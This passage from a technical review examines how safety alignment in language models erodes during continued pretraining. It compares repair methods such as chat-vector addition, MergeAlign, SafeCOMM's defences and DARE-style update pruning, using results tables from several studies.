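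On Mistral, the same threshold of 0.5 gave an average ASR of 72.4%, slightly worse than no projection. In a separate test of one task order, ASR stayed between 72.9% and 77.5% for thresholds from 0.1 to 0.5, and only a threshold of 1.0 brought it near its original level. A comparison at a single threshold could therefore make the method look useless or fully effective. Evaluations should test each method at a range of strengths, and each strength on updates of several measured norms, because a setting that protects a small update may leave too much damage in one twice as large.

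## Continued pretraining of aligned models

The best-tested way to restore alignment after continued pretraining is to train the base model, then add the difference between the developer's aligned and base weights. In experiments with Llama 2 and Chinese text, this produced fewer unsafe answers than continuing to pretrain the aligned model. Methods that delete part of the update are riskier, because a long training run can change the weights so much that removing a tenth of the changes makes the model unusable.

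### A longer run on plain text

Continued pretraining uses many more tokens than task fine-tuning. The runs in this section range from 100 million to 500 billion tokens. By comparison, five passes over GSM8K's roughly 7,500 training problems, at about 200 tokens each, come to 7.5 million. The continued pretraining text consists of news articles, technical reports or code. Training on it doesn't reward refusals, so they can weaken without raising the training loss.

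A developer can start from either the base or the aligned model. Let A be the aligned weights minus the base weights, and let D and D′ be the changes from continued pretraining:

```
Base start:      W = W_base + D
Aligned start:   W = W_aligned + D′ = W_base + A + D′
```

A works as a safety vector, although it also contains everything else the model learned in instruction tuning. If continued pretraining starts from the base model, there is no alignment to lose, and adding A once must supply all of the model's refusals. If it starts from the aligned model, the weights already include A, so adding it again doubles whatever part of A D′ has left intact.

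If D and D′ were equal, both routes would produce the same model. In practice, D′ can undo parts of A, because training updates the aligned weights without any constraint to preserve them. D cannot undo A, but A was fitted to the old base weights and may work less well on the new ones.

### How much an aligned start loses

Li and Lee (2024), in *Examining Forgetting in Continual Pre-training of Aligned Large Language Models*, trained Llama-2-7B-Chat on 1 billion tokens of Traditional Chinese. They measured toxic output with ToxiGen, a set of prompts about minority groups, in English and in Chinese translation. They measured truthfulness with TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model prefers true answers to common misconceptions.

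| Model | Chinese prompts answered in Chinese | Toxic output, English | Toxic output, Chinese | TruthfulQA, English |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 79.45 | 20.30 | 24.80 | 39.0 |
| Aligned model | 0.95 | 0.03 | 0.22 | 44.6 |
| After continued pretraining | 83.50 | 0.05 | 5.74 | 40.2 |
| First ten layers frozen | 89.20 | 0.08 | 7.12 | 41.7 |
| Last ten layers frozen | 76.25 | 0.01 | 4.69 | 40.4 |
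| LoRA, learning rate 0.00003 | 28.85 | 0.03 | 0.79 | 43.6 |
| LoRA, learning rate 0.0003 | 90.85 | 0.07 | 7.97 | 42.5 |

Toxicity hardly changed in English but rose in Chinese, by about 22% of the gap between the aligned and base models. Part of the rise may come from the change in response language. The aligned model had answered Chinese prompts almost entirely in English, and among the further-trained models in the table, those that used more Chinese also produced more toxic text. Alignment training may also have covered Chinese less well.

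LoRA looked much safer than full training at the same learning rate, but the model had barely learned to answer in Chinese. At ten times that rate, the LoRA model learned to do so slightly better than the fully trained model and produced more toxic text. Freezing layers didn't solve the problem either.

These scores don't measure refusals. A model can avoid insulting minorities and still explain how to build a bomb. The Chinese output had also become very repetitive, which may have affected the toxicity classifier.

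*Balancing Continuous Pre-Training and Instruction Fine-Tuning* (Jindal, Badrinath and colleagues, 2024) measures how instruction following declines as the corpus grows. Llama-3-8B-Instruct was trained on recent news articles, and the share of IFEval prompts for which it followed every instruction fell from 35.3% to 29.2% after 100 million tokens and to 22.6% after 1 billion. The base model scores 9.1%, so a billion tokens erased about half of the gain from alignment. TruthfulQA scores did not fall, unlike in Li and Lee's experiment. This is again indirect evidence about safety, since following formatting instructions and refusing harmful requests are different skills.

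### Which models the telecom study repaired

*SafeCOMM* reports the highest harm rates, for Llama-3-8B-Tele-it and Gemma-2B-Tele-it. Their developers trained base models further on telecom documents and then instruction-tuned them on data without explicit safety examples, so the harm rates don't reflect alignment lost through continued pretraining. *SafeCOMM* also fine-tuned ordinary aligned models on telecom questions. The table shows the percentage of harmful answers on DirectHarm. SafeInstruct mixes refusals into the training data; for the two continually pretrained models, this meant another epoch of instruction tuning with 2,500 safety examples.

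| Model and training | Aligned reference | Before repair | SafeInstruct | Safe LoRA | SafeMERGE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, fine-tuned on questions | 11.3 | 27.0 | 10.1 | 12.7 | 8.7 |
| Llama-3-8B-Tele-it, continued pretraining | 12.2 | 78.2 | 15.5 | 22.8 | 14.3 |
| Gemma-2B-Tele-it, continued pretraining | 6.8 | 77.7 | 13.5 | 21.5 | 11.9 |

For the last two rows, the reference is apparently the standard instruction-tuned model of the same size, which is not an earlier version of the telecom model. The gap between 12.2% and 78.2% therefore combines the effect of missing safety training with any effect of the telecom text. Giving the plain Llama 3 base model the same instruction tuning, without the telecom text, would separate the two effects.

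All three defences removed most harmful answers with little loss of performance. On a set of telecom questions, the Llama model kept 88% of its advantage over the reference model with Safe LoRA and 94% with SafeMERGE.

It is less clear how Safe LoRA and SafeMERGE changed the weights. The researchers write that they extracted LoRA layers from the continually pretrained models, but they don't explain how, what rank they used or which weights they subtracted. A low-rank extraction would capture only the strongest directions of a full-rank update. If the rest of the update stayed in the model, the defences acted on a small part of the change. If the researchers discarded the rest, the models would probably have lost more of their telecom knowledge.

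The choice of which weights to subtract matters even more. The update relative to the base model is D plus the later instruction tuning, and shrinking it would move the model towards base weights that contain no refusals. The update relative to the aligned model also includes −A, which completely reverses alignment. An exact projector onto the alignment directions would keep −A in full, because A defines those directions.

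*SafeCOMM* gives the formula for Safe LoRA's fast substitute for exact projection, which mostly shrinks an update. The most likely explanation for the results is therefore that the researchers measured the update from the aligned model, and Safe LoRA returned some weight matrices almost to their aligned values. That would be a useful repair, but it would not show that projection can separate the changes that add telecom knowledge from those that remove refusals.

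### Adding the alignment difference

Several groups independently proposed adding A to a continually pretrained base model:

```
W_repaired = W_continued + (W_aligned - W_base)
```

In *Chat Vector*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2023) trained the Llama-2-13B base model on 3.1 billion tokens of Traditional Chinese before adding the difference, which they call a chat vector. They also added a chat vector to Chinese-LLaMA, which other developers had adapted to Chinese. Some versions were also fine-tuned on Chinese instructions. The table gives the average percentage of unsafe answers over seven categories of Chinese safety prompts, as GPT-3.5 judged them, and the percentage of answers in Chinese.

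| Model | Version | Unsafe | In Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traditional Chinese Llama 2 | Base start, fine-tuned | 21.4 | 99.9 |
| | Aligned start, fine-tuned | 7.9 | 99.9 |
| | Base start, plus vector | 6.1 | 62.6 |
| | Base start, fine-tuned, plus vector | 3.4 | 100 |
| Chinese-LLaMA | Base start, plus half the vector | 16.2 | 99.9 |
| | Base start, plus vector | 0.7 | 20.9 |
| | Base start, fine-tuned | 1.7 | 100 |
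| | Base start, fine-tuned, plus half the vector | 0.4 | 100 |

The vector cut unsafe answers from 21.4% to 3.4% in the fine-tuned Llama 2 model. The version that started from an aligned model gave 7.9% unsafe answers after the same fine-tuning. In a separate test without fine-tuning, which used Chinese prompts likely to provoke toxic text, the average toxicity score was 0.07 when training started from a base model and the vector was added, 0.11 when it started from an aligned model, and 0.16 when it started from a base model without the vector.

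The Chinese-LLaMA results show that a low harm rate can be misleading. With the full vector, only 0.7% of answers were unsafe, but almost four-fifths were not in Chinese because the vector had largely brought back the English-speaking aligned model. Halving the vector restored the Chinese answers but lost much of the safety. Only combining fine-tuning with half the vector did well on both measures, and fine-tuning alone had already reduced unsafe answers to 1.7%.

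Changes to the vocabulary create another difficulty. Adding Chinese tokens, for example, gives the embeddings and output layer a different shape from those in the original models, so the subtraction is undefined for these layers. Huang and colleagues left them out when they repaired Breeze, a Chinese model based on Mistral, and again used half the vector.

Jindal and colleagues call the same difference an instruction residual. They trained the Llama 3 base model on 1 billion tokens of news, then added the residual. The resulting model followed every instruction in 37.5% of IFEval prompts, compared with 22.6% for the aligned model trained on the same news. On GSM8K, adding the residual preserved problem-solving better than answer formatting. The model solved 73.2% of problems, close to the original aligned model's 75.1%, but scored 49.5% when answers had to follow the prescribed format, compared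 with 75.0% for the original. Jindal and colleagues did not test refusals.

MergeAlign, the method in *Combining Domain and Alignment Vectors Provides Better Knowledge-Safety Trade-offs in LLMs* (2024), adds a domain vector and an alignment vector to the base weights:

```
W_merged = W_base + (W_domain - W_base) + (W_aligned - W_base)
         = W_domain + (W_aligned - W_base)
```

The second line is the chat vector formula again. The researchers applied it to Llama 3 models specialised in medicine and finance, whose developers had mixed instructions into the pretraining text. The merged models were as safe as Llama-3-8B-Instruct on two sets of harmful prompts and lost little domain performance. Preference training with LoRA worked less well, making the medical model about 15% safer and the finance model no safer, while reducing the domain scores of both.

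### How far apart the models can move

Adding A works only if it still has roughly the same effect after continued pretraining. For the safety loss, a second-order approximation gives:

```
effect of A on the new model ≈ effect of A on the base model + AᵀHD
```

H describes the curvature of the loss at the base weights. The last term is the interaction between the two changes, and it doubles when D doubles. If this term is positive and large enough, it cancels the improvement expected from A.

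Song and Zheng (2026), in *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models*, give a related bound for averaging two models:

```
loss of the average - average of the losses ≤ (L / 8) · distance²
```

L is the maximum curvature, so doubling the distance between the models quadruples the worst-case bound. They consider a shared starting checkpoint the most important condition for successful merging, because it normally keeps this distance small. A long enough training run can remove that advantage. The bound gives no practical cutoff, since L is unknown for a real model and the actual loss may be far lower.

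In the MergeAlign experiment, the merged models were about equally far from the domain model and the aligned model. By the formula, the distance to the domain model is the length of A, and the distance to the aligned model is the length of D. So addition worked in a case where, by this rough measure, continued pretraining had moved the weights about as far as alignment had.

Adding the alignment vector to Qwen-2.5-Math-7B made the model less safe and worse at mathematics, whereas the same procedure made a Qwen programming model safer with little loss of skill. The researchers suggest that mathematical reasoning is unusually sensitive to weight changes. Another possible explanation is that the mathematics model is further from its base model. Comparing the lengths of D for the two models would test this.

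Transfers between model generations also have mixed results. Jindal and colleagues added Llama 3.1's residual to the Llama 3 base model, and the resulting model followed instructions better than Llama 3's own aligned version. With 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen models, a residual from the neighbouring generation had almost no effect. They attribute the weaker results to model size, but the two Qwen generations may also differ more than Llama 3 and Llama 3.1 do.

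### DARE fails on large changes

Fine-tuned models can lose most of their individual weight changes and still work, provided that the changes are small. Yu, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Language Models are Super Mario*, demonstrated this with DARE, short for Drop And REscale. It sets each change to zero with probability p and enlarges the others to compensate:

```
ΔW_i  →  0                  with probability p
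ΔW_i  →  ΔW_i / (1 - p)     otherwise

[ 6  -4 ]      p = 0.5      [ 12   0 ]
[ 8   3 ]   ------------>   [  0   6 ]
```

The example shows one possible draw. Averaged over many draws, every entry keeps its original value. Yu and colleagues found that DARE could usually remove 90% of the changes with little effect on performance, and 99% in a 70-billion-parameter mathematics model. When the remaining changes were not enlarged, removing 30% or 40% noticeably reduced performance. Removing the smallest changes was usually worse than removing random ones.

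The method failed on the programming model WizardCoder-Python-13B when the model's update was measured from Llama 2 instead of Code Llama. WizardCoder is a fine-tuned version of Code Llama, which is itself Llama 2 after further training on 500 billion tokens, mostly code. The table shows the range that contains the middle 80% of the weight changes.

| Fine-tuned model | Weights subtracted | Middle 80% of changes |
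|---|---|---|
| WizardCoder-Python-13B | Code Llama | ±0.00018 |
| WizardMath-13B | Llama 2 | ±0.0006 |
| WizardLM-13B | Llama 2 | ±0.0016 |
| WizardCoder-Python-13B | Llama 2 | ±0.038 |

In the last case, dropping only 10% of the changes reduced the share of HumanEval problems solved from 63.41% to zero. The first and last rows describe the same model, so the failure comes from the size of the update, not from anything unusual in the model's final weights. Yu and colleagues conclude that DARE works when changes stay within about 0.002 and fails when they reach about 0.03, as they can after continued pretraining.

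The algebra explains why. DARE preserves each change on average, but any single draw contains an error:

```
expected squared error = p / (1 - p) · ΔW_i²
```

The typical error is three times the typical change at p = 0.9 and a third of it at p = 0.1. If the changes follow a bell curve, the ranges in the table imply a typical change of 0.0005 for WizardMath and 0.03 for WizardCoder measured from Llama 2. Dropping 90% of the WizardMath update therefore disturbs each weight by about 0.0014, while dropping 10% of the WizardCoder update disturbs each weight by about 0.01, seven times as much.

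If the weights are typically around 0.02, a change of 0.03 may be larger than the weights themselves. Dropping a tenth of such an update would then be nearly as destructive as deleting a tenth of the model's weights. When Yu and colleagues deleted a tenth of WizardCoder's weights, it again solved no HumanEval problems.

The size limit rests on one model with an exceptionally long training run, and there are no results for weight changes between 0.002 and 0.03. A run of 1 billion tokens, which takes 1,000 steps at a million tokens per batch, could fall on either side of the limit. At a learning rate of 0.00003, Adam would move a weight by about 0.001 if its steps pointed in random directions and by 0.03 if they all pointed the same way. Anyone considering such a method can measure the weight changes first.

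Safety methods that delete parts of an update carry the same risk. After mathematics training, IRR may reset about 30% of weights to their aligned values. If these weights were chosen at random, the resulting noise would be 46% as large as the update. For a typical change of 0.03, that is 0.014 per weight, more than in the failed DARE test. IRR's selection and compensation might reduce the damage, but a setting that suits task fine-tuning could ruin a model after a long pretraining run. Projection can cause a similar disturbance if it removes a substantial share of the pretraining update.

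Developers can avoid the problem in later fine-tuning by choosing a closer reference point. After continued pretraining, they can align the new model and save the aligned weights. Any later task update is then small relative to those weights, just as WizardCoder's update is small relative to Code Llama.

### Constraining the run or aligning afterwards

Null-space and gradient constraints require an aligned start, because a base model has no refusals for them to protect. The experiments with NSPO and SPF used only thousands of examples, so they give little guidance on runs of billions of tokens, where small leaks through the constraints would have far more steps to accumulate. Constraints built from English prompts could also work less well when the training language changes, since Li and Lee found the rise in toxicity almost entirely in Chinese.

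The usual alternative is to continue pretraining first and do alignment training afterwards, which can be expensive. Jindal and colleagues note that Meta used 10 million human-annotated examples for Llama 3's instruction tuning. A much smaller dataset can still help. The 2,500 safety examples in *SafeCOMM* reduced harmful answers from 78.2% to 15.5%, close to SafeMERGE's 14.3% and better than Safe LoRA's 22.8%.

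Developers can combine training with vector addition. In Huang and colleagues' Llama 2 experiment, fine-tuning the model and then adding the chat vector made it safer than either step alone, and the addition required no further training. But neither this study nor *SafeCOMM* tested whether the repaired models also refused harmless requests.
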